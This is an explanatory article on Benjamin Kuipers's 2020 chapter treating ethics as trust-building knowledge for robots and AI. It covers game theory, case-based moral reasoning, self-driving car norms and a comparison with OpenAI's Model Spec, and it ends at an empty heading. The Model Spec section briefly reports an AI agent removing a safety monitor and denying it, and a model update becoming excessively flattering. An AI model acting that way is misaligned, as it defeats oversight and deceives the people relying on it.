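# Benjamin Kuipers's "Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Computer Science" (2020): ethics as knowledge that machines can use

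## What the chapter says ethics is for, and why trust is central

"Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Computer Science" (2020) is a book chapter by Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. The ethics of AI covers how people should build and use artificial intelligence and how AI systems that act on their own should behave. Kuipers treats ethics as a body of knowledge that a society passes to its members so that they can trust one another and cooperate. He argues that robots, AI systems and corporations need the same knowledge because they also make decisions that affect people.

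The chapter belongs to *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2020. Its editors were Markus Dubber, a law professor at the University of Toronto, Frank Pasquale of the University of Maryland and Sunit Das of Toronto's medical faculty. In *Editors' Preface*, Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2019) date the idea to late 2017 and describe the plan as interdisciplinary and international. Dubber told the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2020) that he liked such handbooks for the chance to define a field's canon. The book has 44 chapters and 881 pages. Kuipers wrote chapter 22 (pages 421 to 441), which opens the fourth part. Most contributors to that part write from a single discipline or about a region, and the chapters after his cover engineering, then cognitive science and economics. His opening definitions of AI and of ethics also appear, almost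 word for word, in the publisher's description of the whole volume.

Kuipers has spent his career studying commonsense knowledge, such as how a person or a robot finds its way around a place it only partly knows. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), a later and longer version of the chapter's argument, he describes ethics as another foundational domain of commonsense knowledge, alongside space, objects and actions. In his lecture slides *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, he places morality, ethics and trust under commonsense knowledge of the social world, near the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He therefore asks what ethical knowledge does for those who have it, and how an agent with little time and information could use it, rather than offering universal answers about right and wrong.

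Kuipers's chapter gives two reasons why AI raises ethical questions. First, AI is a powerful technology, like genetic engineering or nuclear power, and its uses can help or hurt people. Second, unlike those technologies, some AI systems choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars and high-speed trading systems. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) explains that humans supply the goals and the planning algorithms, but the choice is the machine's own in the sense that the algorithms then generate subgoals to suit the situation as the machine perceives it, without anyone approving each step in advance. He writes that people should be able to expect ethical behaviour from such a system, which requires researchers to understand ethical knowledge well enough to build it in.

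### Beliefs that steer people toward mutual gain

Kuipers defines ethics as "a set of beliefs that a society conveys to its individual members" to encourage positive-sum interactions and discourage negative-sum ones. A positive-sum interaction leaves the participants better off in total. Trade is the standard example, since each side gets something it values more than what it gave up. A negative-sum interaction leaves the participants worse off in total. The victim of a theft typically loses more than the thief gains, and a fight can leave both sides worse off. Kuipers admits that the distinction is not always clear, because a society may need violence to defend itself, and that defence is itself a cooperative project.

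Kuipers takes terms such as "positive-sum" and "zero-sum" from game theory, and he uses the theory of evolution to explain why they matter, since groups that cooperate tend to do better than groups that do not. He also draws on Robert Wright's and Steven Pinker's hopeful view of history, in which societies have grown safer, richer and more just over the centuries as their ethics changed. His definition of ethics doesn't depend on that view, because a society can use ethics to promote cooperation whether or not societies have improved over the long run.

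Kuipers says that philosophers would call his position rule consequentialism. A consequentialist judges by results. An act consequentialist would judge a particular lie by its consequences, while a rule consequentialist considers what happens when a whole society adopts a rule against lying, and judges the lie by that rule. Utilitarians, who hold the most familiar version of consequentialism, add up the pleasures and pains of individuals, whereas Kuipers judges by whether the society survives and thrives.

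Such results take decades or centuries to appear, so no one can consult them before deciding whether to keep a promise. People therefore need short principles that they can explain and teach to newcomers, such as children and immigrants. For machines to apply these principles too, they must be able to learn them or engineers must be able to program them. Kuipers proposes a format for this based on stored cases.

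Kuipers argues that individuals have reason to behave ethically because they benefit when their society prospers, which makes ethical behaviour "nonobvious self-interest". This is plausible for a typical member over the long run. It is less convincing for anyone whom a rule regularly harms more than it helps, and a net gain for the society does not determine who receives it (Kuipers discusses fairness later, in relation to the economy). People outside the society are an even harder problem for this argument. In a later viewpoint article in *AI and Society*, Kuipers concedes that trust and cooperation among a society's members do not guarantee that it treats others well.

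### From principles to resources

Kuipers argues that ethical principles show people how to be trustworthy. Trustworthy behaviour earns trust, trust makes cooperation possible, and cooperation produces resources that help the society thrive.

Kuipers takes his definition of trust from the management scholars Rousseau and colleagues (1998). To trust someone is to be willing to be vulnerable to them because you expect good intentions or good behaviour. Trustworthiness is the property of being safe to trust. One can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust a swindler or refuse to trust an honest stranger, and the chain requires both.

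Barn raising shows how trust makes cooperation possible. A farmer who spends a day on a neighbour's barn gets nothing for it at first, and the neighbour might never return the favour. The farmer accepts that risk because he expects a day's work in return, and together they get two barns that neither could easily have raised alone. Kuipers extends the example to public works. Taxpayers who help pay for a canal in one region trust that taxes will later pay for one that serves their own. Each success is evidence that the partners can be trusted, which makes the next project easier to start, while exploitation reduces trust and makes the next project harder to start.

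Another kind of cooperation has no specific partners and relies on social norms, which Kuipers defines as regularities of behaviour that members of a society can generally count on, including laws, moral rules and conventions. A café can leave its condiments out for everyone because customers do not pocket the extras. On a two-way road, only a painted stripe separates drivers from oncoming traffic, yet they stay on their own side even when it is congested and the other is clear. Each driver makes this small sacrifice because nearly everyone else does too.

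Norms of this kind increase resources mainly by saving them. In the 2018 article, Kuipers asks the reader to imagine roads on which anyone may drive anywhere, as they could before the early twentieth century. Everyone would have to go slowly, and there would still be jams and crashes. A rule to keep right takes a little freedom from each driver but lets everyone travel faster and more safely. On a larger scale, norms against killing and stealing let people use far fewer resources to guard themselves and repair losses. *Trust and Cooperation* adds, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that trust reduces the number of possibilities an agent has to plan for, a benefit that matters to a computer scientist. For example, a driver could hardly plan a trip across town if they had to prepare for every car to run every red light.

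Kuipers says in the 2018 article that his argument "inverts this usual dependency". On the usual view, morality is the foundation of good behaviour, and trust is the reliance that people can then place in it. Kuipers argues that societies need resources, so they need cooperation, which requires trust, and that they have ethics because it produces trustworthy people. He still treats trust as a result of ethical principles, but he makes the need for trust the reason for having them.

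Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argued in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that much cooperation happens without trust. The reply in *Trust and Cooperation* is largely about how to define trust. The three scholars use the word only when we think the other person takes our interests to heart, which excludes strangers who obey the same traffic lights. Those strangers do trust each other if trust is defined more broadly as accepting vulnerability. Kuipers grants that a credible threat of punishment can produce cooperation without trust, because it removes the risk of exploitation. His claim that cooperation requires trust therefore applies to voluntary cooperation, where it is nearly true by definition. The empirical question is how much of a society's cooperation is voluntary. Kuipers sides with legal scholars who attribute most trustworthy behaviour to willing compliance more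 than to legal penalties.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and a repair

People need ethics to push them to cooperate because self-interest often doesn't lead them to. Kuipers shows this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player in a game has a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the player prefers it, and a "rational" player picks the action with the highest expected score. A utility function could include concern for other people, but Kuipers observes that modellers usually base it on the player's own reward.

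His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two partners in crime, A and B, in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. A prisoner who testifies while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves four years. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves three. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the partner, that is) and testifying counts as defecting. The 2018 article gives these payoffs, in years lost, with A's number first:

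| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. Defecting saves A one year in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both defect and serve six years in total, instead of the two they would have served if both had cooperated.

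Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either prisoner could go free by defecting.

The Public Goods Game extends the trap to larger groups. Players put money into a pot, the organiser multiplies it, and everyone gets an equal share. With four players and a pot that doubles, each player gets back two dollars if everyone puts in one. But each dollar returns only fifty cents to the player who put it in, so in equilibrium nobody contributes. Kuipers's chapter notes that people in experiments tend to avoid this equilibrium and do better as a result, so the standard model is missing something about them.

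According to Kuipers, the payoffs leave out trustworthiness. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) adds it directly by giving players 1 point for cooperating and subtracting 1 point for defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A defects** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

If B cooperates, A now gets 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 by cooperating and −4 by defecting. Cooperating is one point better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Two players who care only about their own totals therefore reach the best joint outcome.

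The numbers work out because the temptation in this version is small. Defecting gained each prisoner exactly one year, so any reward and penalty that together exceed 1 will reverse the choice, and Kuipers's add up to 2. In *AI and Society*, published in 2023, he drops the prisoners and describes a game for rewards. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector takes 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Applying the same plus and minus 1 to those payoffs gives:

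| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 | 0, 5 becomes 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 becomes 4, 1 | 1, 1 becomes 0, 0 |

If the partner defects, A still does better by cooperating, which earns 1 rather than 0. If the partner cooperates, A now gets 4 either way. The repair therefore creates a tie in the case where trust is at stake, when the partner has made himself vulnerable and A must decide whether to exploit that. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the new game, but so are both outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

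With a reward *r* for cooperating and a penalty *p* for defecting, cooperation beats defection against a cooperator only if 3 + *r* is greater than 5 − *p*, so *r* + *p* must exceed 2. Against a defector, the sum only has to exceed 1. If it is 1.5, each player does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. If the game's payoffs are all multiplied by ten, the sum needed to make cooperation better against a cooperator rises to 20, so a bonus that keeps people honest when the stakes are small may not work when they are large.

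Kuipers gives no such calculation, but he admits in a parenthesis that the strategy is "not robust to the choice of reward and penalty values". He makes a similar complaint about the best-known rival solution, in which the same two players meet repeatedly, so each has future payoffs to protect. He objects that this approach gives different answers for finite and infinite series of games and assumes implausible powers of memory and inference.

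Kuipers answers the objection that the altered table is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma by saying that "this is exactly the point". He argues that when the supposedly rational choice is clearly worse than an available alternative, the model is probably missing something important, and here it is missing trustworthiness. His wording is stronger by 2023, when "likely to be wrong" becomes "must be incorrect".

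How good this reply is depends on what the numbers represent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that any consistent set of preferences can be represented by some utility function, but Kuipers points out that nothing guarantees that this function matches the figures in the puzzle. If A would hate to betray B, years in jail are the wrong measure of what A wants, and the first table is wrong. If A would not mind, the first table is correct, and adding a bonus for loyalty describes a different, nicer prisoner. We cannot tell from the bad outcome alone which case we have, so "must be incorrect" is too strong. The difficulty is smaller for a robot because an engineer chooses its utility function. The repair then serves as a design instruction, though the engineer still has to work out how large the bonus should be.

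Some critics want the payoffs to include only "objective" quantities such as money or jail time. Kuipers replies that a good poker player considers an opponent's willingness to bluff as well as the odds of the cards. The comparison doesn't fully support his point, because a poker player uses that judgment to predict the opponent and still plays for money. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, even if A knows that B will stay silent, A serves one year less by testifying. Only a change in what A values would alter the choice, and Kuipers thinks the job of ethics is to instill such values.

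### Members of society that are not human

Kuipers's chapter extends membership in society, traditionally limited to people, to anything else that interacts in it and decides how to act. This includes robots such as self-driving cars, AI systems without bodies such as trading systems and social networks, and large institutions (companies, governments, churches and unions). Ethics has the same function for all of them. They should engage in positive-sum interactions and avoid negative-sum ones, support the norms that others rely on, and show that they deserve trust. Kuipers then proposes nine norms for cars, personal data and the economy that put this into practice.

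The inclusion of corporations goes back to Kuipers (2012), *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*. Kuipers thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was very small and argued that people already share the world with another kind of artificial agent, the corporation. A corporation has goals, makes plans and acts on them. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and even more in the heads of its staff. It is also distinct from any one of the people in it, as Apple showed when it dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

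Yet Kuipers insists in the same paper that "a corporation is not a person". It probably has no consciousness, so it cannot feel the shame and guilt through which social pressure works on people. It can also split, merge or own other corporations, which makes responsibility hard to assign. He still holds corporations to the Golden Rule, and he disputes the common belief that American law obliges companies to maximise profit above all else. He reads the court decisions as allowing directors to consider workers, customers and neighbours if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interest. This is an early form of the 2020 chapter's "nonobvious self-interest". He also suggests that a company, which has no conscience of its own, might find ways to draw on the moral sense of its human members instead of overruling it.

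Kuipers wrote in 2018 that a robot will lose its place in society if it cannot meet the responsibilities of membership, but that only its designer, maker or owner will care about the loss. He thought this was reason enough to hold robots to those responsibilities. An agent can therefore be a member in his sense without feelings or legal personhood, as long as it makes decisions that others must be able to rely on. In *AI and Society* he compared trust in the AI of 2023 to trust in a climbing rope, which a climber checks for strength but does not suspect of bad intentions. He expected that as AI agents took on subtler judgments, people would come to assess them much as they assess one another, by reputation and behavior.

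## How a machine would store and use ethical knowledge

A robot can follow a society's norms only if it has them in a form it can use. *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* calls for short, teachable principles. In the abstract for his lecture *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, Kuipers treats these principles as heuristics, workable ways to approximate an action's long-term effects on society, which no individual could calculate.

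His 2018 article, *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, adds performance requirements. Some moral decisions, such as those made while driving, leave almost no time to think. Situations also vary endlessly, and Kuipers compares the boundary between right and wrong actions to the edge of a fractal, which a simple curve can approximate but never match. Nobody could write all that detail down in advance, so the agent has to learn. Short rules are quick to apply but follow the boundary poorly, while careful analysis follows it better but is too slow for urgent decisions. Kuipers therefore proposes combining several kinds of knowledge that work at different speeds.

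### Virtue, duty and utility as parts of one system

Philosophers commonly sort ethical theories into three families. Utilitarians judge an action by the welfare it produces, deontologists by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. Kuipers does not choose among them, citing a children's poem about blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole. Applied ethics gives him some support, since people working on medical questions, for example, use whichever framework gives a clear answer to the case. The 2018 article pairs each theory with a method from AI.

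| Theory | AI method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | Reasoning from stored cases | Can follow fine distinctions | Needs many well-labelled cases |
| Deontology | Rules and constraints | Fast and easy to explain | Exceptions and unintended consequences |
| Utilitarianism | Optimising a utility function | Handles uncertainty | Slow to set up properly |

Optimisation has the most developed mathematics. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, tells an agent to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility, given its evidence *e*:

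EU(*a* | *e*) = Σ P(Result(*a*) = *s′* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s′*)

The sum runs over every state *s′* that might result, with each state's utility U(*s′*) weighted by its probability. Programmers like this formula because it splits an ethical decision into two jobs, defining U and searching for the best action. A selfish U leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and even a generous one takes a lot of work to apply. Analysts who build such models in medicine have to list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities, interview patients about what they value, and then check how much errors in the estimates would change the answer. A car has no time for this in an emergency, so Kuipers mostly reserves utilitarian reasoning for judging quick decisions afterwards.

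Rules are fast enough, but they have exceptions. A rule against cutting into people with sharp knives needs an exception for a qualified surgeon performing a necessary operation. Kuipers notes in the lecture abstract that a rule can resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a prisoner regards testifying against a partner as forbidden, the only option left is to stay silent. A flat prohibition has an advantage over the bonus for trustworthiness in his later work because it works however large the temptation is.

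Virtue ethics has a less obvious match in case-based reasoning, an AI method in which a program finds the stored situations most like the present one and adapts what the agent did then. Virtue ethicists hold that people learn good conduct through practice, as a carpenter learns a craft, and Kuipers points out that much of this knowledge consists of good and bad examples. But the method covers only part of what virtue ethicists mean, since they also care about motives. Stored cases don't give an agent the desire to resemble the good examples, which Kuipers assumes it already has.

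The three methods can also disagree. Kuipers asks whether a surgeon may sacrifice one patient to save five others, and answers that a good surgeon stays loyal to the patient. He then asks whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but leaves his answer unfinished ("Well, . . ."). He suggests using each method to rule out unacceptable options and to rank the rest. This narrows the choice but does not settle which method should prevail when one rules out an option that another requires.

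### One format, from experience to rule

Kuipers suggests that a single format might hold several of these kinds of knowledge. The chapter covers the idea in one short paragraph (in the online edition, under a misplaced heading about fairness in the economy) and refers readers to the 2018 article for the detail.

An agent's ethical knowledge is a collection of cases, each written as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩. S is a situation, A is an action someone took in it, S′ is the situation that resulted, and v is a moral evaluation such as "good" or "bad". S can be a single moment or a whole episode.

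Cases differ in how much detail they contain. The richest come from the agent's current experience and include both raw sensor input and descriptions of who is present, how those people are related and what has happened so far. A neural network could produce such descriptions from video. The agent's memory of the event contains less detail, and a story about it contains still less, only a set of statements. When almost all the detail is removed, the case becomes a rule that a certain action leads to a bad result in any situation of a certain type.

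In Kuipers's example, two people, P and Q, are fighting (S₁), P kills Q (A₂), and Q is dead (S₂), which is bad. As an experience, this would contain many particulars. As a story, it could be Cain and Abel, and as a rule, it is "Thou shalt not kill". The rule matches far more situations than the experience does, but is worse at separating those that deserve different verdicts, such as murder and self-defence.

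Suppose the agent now meets a situation in which P and Q are in conflict. It resembles the start of the killing, but it also resembles a second stored case, in which the two are arguing (S₃), they reach an agreement (A₄) and both are alive afterwards (S₄). The agent therefore retrieves two cases:

⟨S₁, A₂, S₂, bad⟩ and ⟨S₃, A₄, S₄, good⟩

The agent concludes that it should avoid A₂ and attempt A₄. Kuipers adds that it might first take other actions to make the situation more like the argument and less like the fight. From the bad case alone, the agent would have learned what to avoid but not what to do.

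The agent must then adapt the old action to the new circumstances, and it can draw on several similar cases to do so. This would be hard for a robot that is only a bystander, because P and Q are the ones who "reach an agreement". The robot would have to turn that into something it can do itself, such as separating them or offering to mediate.

The machine's ethical judgments depend heavily on how it measures similarity between situations. On camera, surgery may look more like a stabbing than like a doctor writing a prescription. Kuipers lists techniques that might identify the morally relevant features, including deep neural networks, but does not choose among them.

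### Fast action and slower learning

The agent uses its cases at several speeds. When it has to act, it retrieves similar cases and adapts their actions, which is fast but sometimes wrong. Once it knows the result and has time, it evaluates and labels what happened and adds the new case to its collection. Utilitarian analysis, which was too slow for the emergency, is useful at this stage because it improves the next decision.

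Explanation happens at about this slower speed. An agent that explains a good decision teaches whoever is listening. One that has to justify a bad decision may notice its mistake, or the listener may correct it. Even if the agent refuses to learn, the listener has a bad example to remember.

Abstraction takes longer because it needs many cases. A hospital robot might repeat a patient's diagnosis where visitors can hear it. The patient complains, and the robot stores the case as bad. After similar incidents with other patients in other rooms, it can compare them with harmless conversations and find that the private information and the presence of outsiders mattered, but the room did not. It can then store a case with far fewer details, which is in effect a rule against discussing diagnoses in front of visitors. In Kuipers's terms, the cluster of cases is a labelled training set from which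 the machine learns to predict how an action will turn out and how to judge it.

A society changes its norms even more slowly. People persuade one another through explanations, but Kuipers thinks the consensus can shift startlingly fast once enough of them share a new view. Children join this process when adults teach them simple cases through rules, stories and labels for things the children have experienced.

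### Where the labels come from, and other gaps

Kuipers calls this a high-level sketch and lists open research problems throughout the article. The most serious concerns v, the evaluation, which he assumes an agent can compute, perhaps after the fact. He asks whether a useful model can start from that assumption. His own theory makes this difficult. If the real test of an action's rule is whether society survives over generations, an agent cannot apply that test any better after acting than before. It has to use a substitute, such as the welfare of the people affected or the labels its teachers supply. A machine that learns from its teachers' labels will also learn their prejudices, and it will have to wait for slow social change to correct them.

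Labels taken from human conduct may not suit robots either. Kuipers cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged decisions in trolley-type problems. Participants blamed robots for failing to make the utilitarian choice but blamed humans for making it. A robot that learned only from how people judge one another would therefore store the wrong judgment of its own choices.

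He also asks whether "before" and "after" situations describe a moral action well enough. An undiscovered lie may lead to much the same situation as the truth would have, so the wrong has to appear elsewhere in the case, presumably in the description of the action. That description needs concepts, some of them hard to learn, such as "non-combatant" and "self-defense", which are Kuipers's examples. Neural networks form useful intermediate concepts on their own, but he noted in 2018 that it was difficult to make these explicit enough to use in an explanation or apply to a new problem.

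Engineers can copy a robot's stored state, but not a human's, so one robot could spend years acquiring moral expertise and others could receive it in moments. Kuipers thinks this is conceivable for sufficiently similar robots and asks what the limits are. He adds that if self-driving cars share a knowledge base, each car's conduct is evidence about all the others, so people could learn quickly whether to trust them. The shared knowledge base would also spread a badly labelled case to every car at once.

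### Other ways to build ethics into machines

Researchers had already proposed many designs by the time the chapter appeared. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines that had been built or were specified in enough detail to build. They use an older division of designs into top-down, which start from a theory, bottom-up, which learn from data, and hybrid. Kuipers's proposal is a hybrid, though he presents no working system or test.

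The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a top-down approach to autonomous weapons, in which an "ethical governor" checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and can override it. Arkin argued that such weapons could be more lawful than soldiers, whose emotions lead to errors and even war crimes. Kuipers notes that many others are sceptical. His own, narrower objection in the 2018 article is that the governor can apply a rule against attacking non-combatants only if the machine can identify them, which is harder than writing the rule.

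Working within game theory, Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamal Jain showed how a player can signal good faith by making a move that looks like a mistake for a selfish player. Suppose one player could take $2 and end the game, but instead lets the other choose between $3 for each of them and $5 for himself alone. The second player is meant to see this as an offer to cooperate and feel obliged to return the favour. The idea fits Kuipers's account of trust well, since the first player accepts vulnerability in the hope of a better joint result. But it relies on the second player's sense of obligation, which Kuipers wants ethics to supply.

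Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, addresses the danger of giving a powerful robot the wrong goal. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility function while recognising that its knowledge of that function is incomplete. It therefore has reason to keep learning what the person wants instead of pursuing a badly chosen goal with catastrophic results. Kuipers describes the method without criticising it, but an example from the start of his 2018 article shows how his aim differs. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot promotes its elderly owner's health and activity by helping him resume his career as a jewel thief. Learning more about what Frank wants might only make the robot readier to help him steal, whereas a norm against stealing would protect the jewels' owners.

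Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold object to relying on virtue ethics at all. They want a "computationally explicit trackable means of decision making", which they hold requires grounding a robot's ethics in deontology and utilitarianism. Kuipers replies that they underestimate how complex the experienced world is and how much an agent must learn to find concise abstractions of it. His reply is a good reason to doubt that explicit rules will be enough, but people still need to find out why a robot did what it did. Stored cases partly meet this need, because an engineer can look up which precedent the robot followed. But if a neural network was used to judge that the precedent was similar, that judgment, the most important step, may still be impossible to inspect.

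### Written guidance for today's models

Companies that develop large language models now publish documents describing how the models should behave. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024, almost four years after Kuipers's chapter, so any comparison between them is not his. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganisation of the spec around underlying values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so that models can use judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

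Like Kuipers's scheme, the Spec combines general principles with firm rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that the 2025 version also included examples of compliant and non-compliant responses, which resemble his cases. Each gives a situation, an action and an evaluation, but not necessarily the result, S′. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. If Kuipers is right that the boundary between good and bad decisions is as intricate as a fractal, this is a serious fault, because examples far from the boundary do little to locate it.

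OpenAI's purpose is different, however, because it makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, while Kuipers starts from the survival of a society. The Spec does include social and professional norms, under "care". According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a model should help users reflect on what they want, but should not privately decide this for them or decide what future society should choose. This is closer to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning than to Kuipers's approach, though he too doubts that an individual agent could calculate what is best for society.

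Kuipers's robot also learns by labeling its own experiences and adding them to its knowledge, whereas OpenAI writes and revises the Spec itself and trains its models to follow it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, which loosely resembles Kuipers's slow social feedback. Training spreads its effects across a model's numerical weights, so nobody can normally look up the example behind a particular answer, as an engineer could with a stored case. This makes Scheutz and Arnold's demand for trackable decisions even harder to meet with OpenAI's models.

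Mowshowitz regards the Spec's values as deontological and contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Kuipers would want both approaches in one system. But his version of virtue depends on a large stock of particular examples, which a written description of good character cannot replace.

Publishing a principle also does not make it a social norm in Kuipers's sense, since a norm is a regularity that others can count on. *SpecEval* recounts that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, contrary to the Spec of the time. When OpenAI published the 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, Constantin reports, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

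## Nine norms for cars, personal data and the economy

In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Kuipers applies his theory to self-driving cars, internet companies that build profiles of their users, and the corporations that control much of a country's wealth. For each, he asks what people would want to be able to trust, and states the answers as numbered social norms. He describes the goal as "a framework for asking useful questions". People already rely on some of the nine norms, often mistakenly, while others would need new laws or new engineering.

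### Cars that cannot promise never to hurt anyone

Kuipers starts with a norm he rejects, SN-0, under which a robot will never harm a human being. He takes it from the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. Even without that clause, no car on a public road could comply, because a person can step out in front of a moving car within its stopping distance.

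Kuipers therefore separates deliberate harm from accidents. SN-1 is a simple duty: "A robot will never deliberately harm a human being." A robot that visibly keeps this duty earns trust. Under SN-2, a robot will be no more likely than a skilled and alert human in the same situation to harm someone by accident. Examiners can test this standard of competence, much as societies restrict new drivers until they have more experience. Kuipers says people also need a norm for when a robot must act to prevent harm, but he never states a general one.

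Many people ask what a car should do if it can only choose which people to kill. Kuipers calls this a Deadly Dilemma. Either choice violates SN-1, and Kuipers pointed out in 2018 that either choice also destroys trust. The public has no reason to allow a car on the road if it would kill a pedestrian to save its passengers, and nobody has a reason to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers.

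Kuipers's solution is SN-3, which requires a robot to learn to anticipate and avoid Deadly Dilemmas. Suppose a car enters a narrow street at its usual speed and people suddenly appear in front of it. By then it may have no good option, but it could have slowed down a few seconds earlier, when the street narrowed. He calls that earlier moment the upstream decision point.

Stopping distance shows why this matters. A car with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared (invented but realistic figures), it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 6.5 metres from 25 km/h. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time.

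People find upstream decision points by asking what would have prevented a bad outcome. Kuipers wants cars to do the same and to store the lesson as a case. Human drivers learn some of these lessons in advance. Kuipers mentions a well-known question on written driving tests about a ball that bounces into the road. The right answer is to slow down or stop, because a child may be running after it.

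### What to do when it is too late to slow down

Critics reply that a Deadly Dilemma could still happen, however careful the car is. Kuipers answers that the car could never be sure it was in one. Its sensors are imperfect, so what it observes fits many slightly different situations, and most of those are Near Misses, which look like Deadly Dilemmas but have a way out without deaths. He writes this as:

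p(NearMiss | Observation) ≫ p(DeadlyDilemma | Observation)

The numbers in this example are invented. On 1,000 occasions, a car with one passenger detects two pedestrians ahead and calculates that it cannot stop in time. In 980 cases the calculation is wrong, perhaps because the pedestrians jump clear, and everyone survives if the car brakes hard. The other 20 are real Deadly Dilemmas, in which braking kills both pedestrians. Always braking therefore causes 40 deaths, while always swerving into a wall, which kills the passenger, causes 1,000. Swerving would mean one fewer death in each real dilemma, but the car cannot tell which cases those are.

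More generally, if the dilemma is real with probability *p* and there are *n* pedestrians, braking causes *pn* expected deaths and swerving causes one. Braking is better as long as *p* is below 1/*n*, which is 50% for two pedestrians and 10% for ten. Kuipers gives no estimate of *p*. Better sensors could sometimes make a car nearly certain that the dilemma is real, and swerving would then cause fewer expected deaths. But SN-1, his other reason for braking, would still forbid the car to kill its passenger deliberately.

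Kuipers concludes that the car should brake at once and steer to minimise the risk of injury. He says the car has behaved ethically even if someone dies, because it did not target anyone and did no worse than a skilled driver would have.

The advice to brake is convincing, but the advice about steering brings back some of the original problem. Suppose that steering left gives one cyclist a 10% chance of injury, while steering right gives each of three pedestrians a 4% chance. Steering left produces fewer expected injuries, 0.10 against 0.12, but it exposes the cyclist to more than twice the risk that each pedestrian would face if the car steered right. A designer who wants the fewest injuries would choose left, and one who wants to limit the risk to any single person would choose right. The car brakes in both cases and neither choice is meant to hit anyone, so SN-1 does not determine which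 way it should steer.

One possible defence is that the risk to the cyclist is foreseen but harm is not intended. The doctrine of double effect relies on this distinction, and Kuipers's reading list for his ethics course, *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (2026), includes Philippa Foot's essay on it. The distinction may explain why steering left is not deliberate harm, but the designer still has to choose which way the car steers.

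In the best-known study of such choices, the Moral Machine, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should kill. Their results, published in 2018, covered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The scenarios also varied the victims' sex, social class and criminality. Kuipers explains that the researchers used the answers to infer how much value people placed on each characteristic.

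In 2022 he objected that the scenario starts too late, after the car has lost its good options, and so leaves out the decision that mattered. A driver in an emergency cannot go back to that earlier decision point, but the car's designers can prepare it to recognise one.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argued that even if the exact situations hardly ever occur, simplified cases can help people work out which moral considerations count, and that designers need to know this when they decide how cars should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. Kuipers's 2022 reply addresses the Moral Machine's scenario and does not refute Keeling's point.

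Slowing down doesn't avoid the problem of distributing risk either. A car could make almost any street safer by going slower, so someone has to decide how much to delay passengers to reduce the danger to pedestrians. In 2018 Kuipers expected society to gain much more safety in return for "slightly more conservative driving". That trade-off seems worthwhile, but accepting it requires a judgment about how much each person's interests count. Kuipers is right that designers should work mainly on avoiding emergencies, but they need moral principles to do it, as Keeling argues.

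### How driverless cars compare with people

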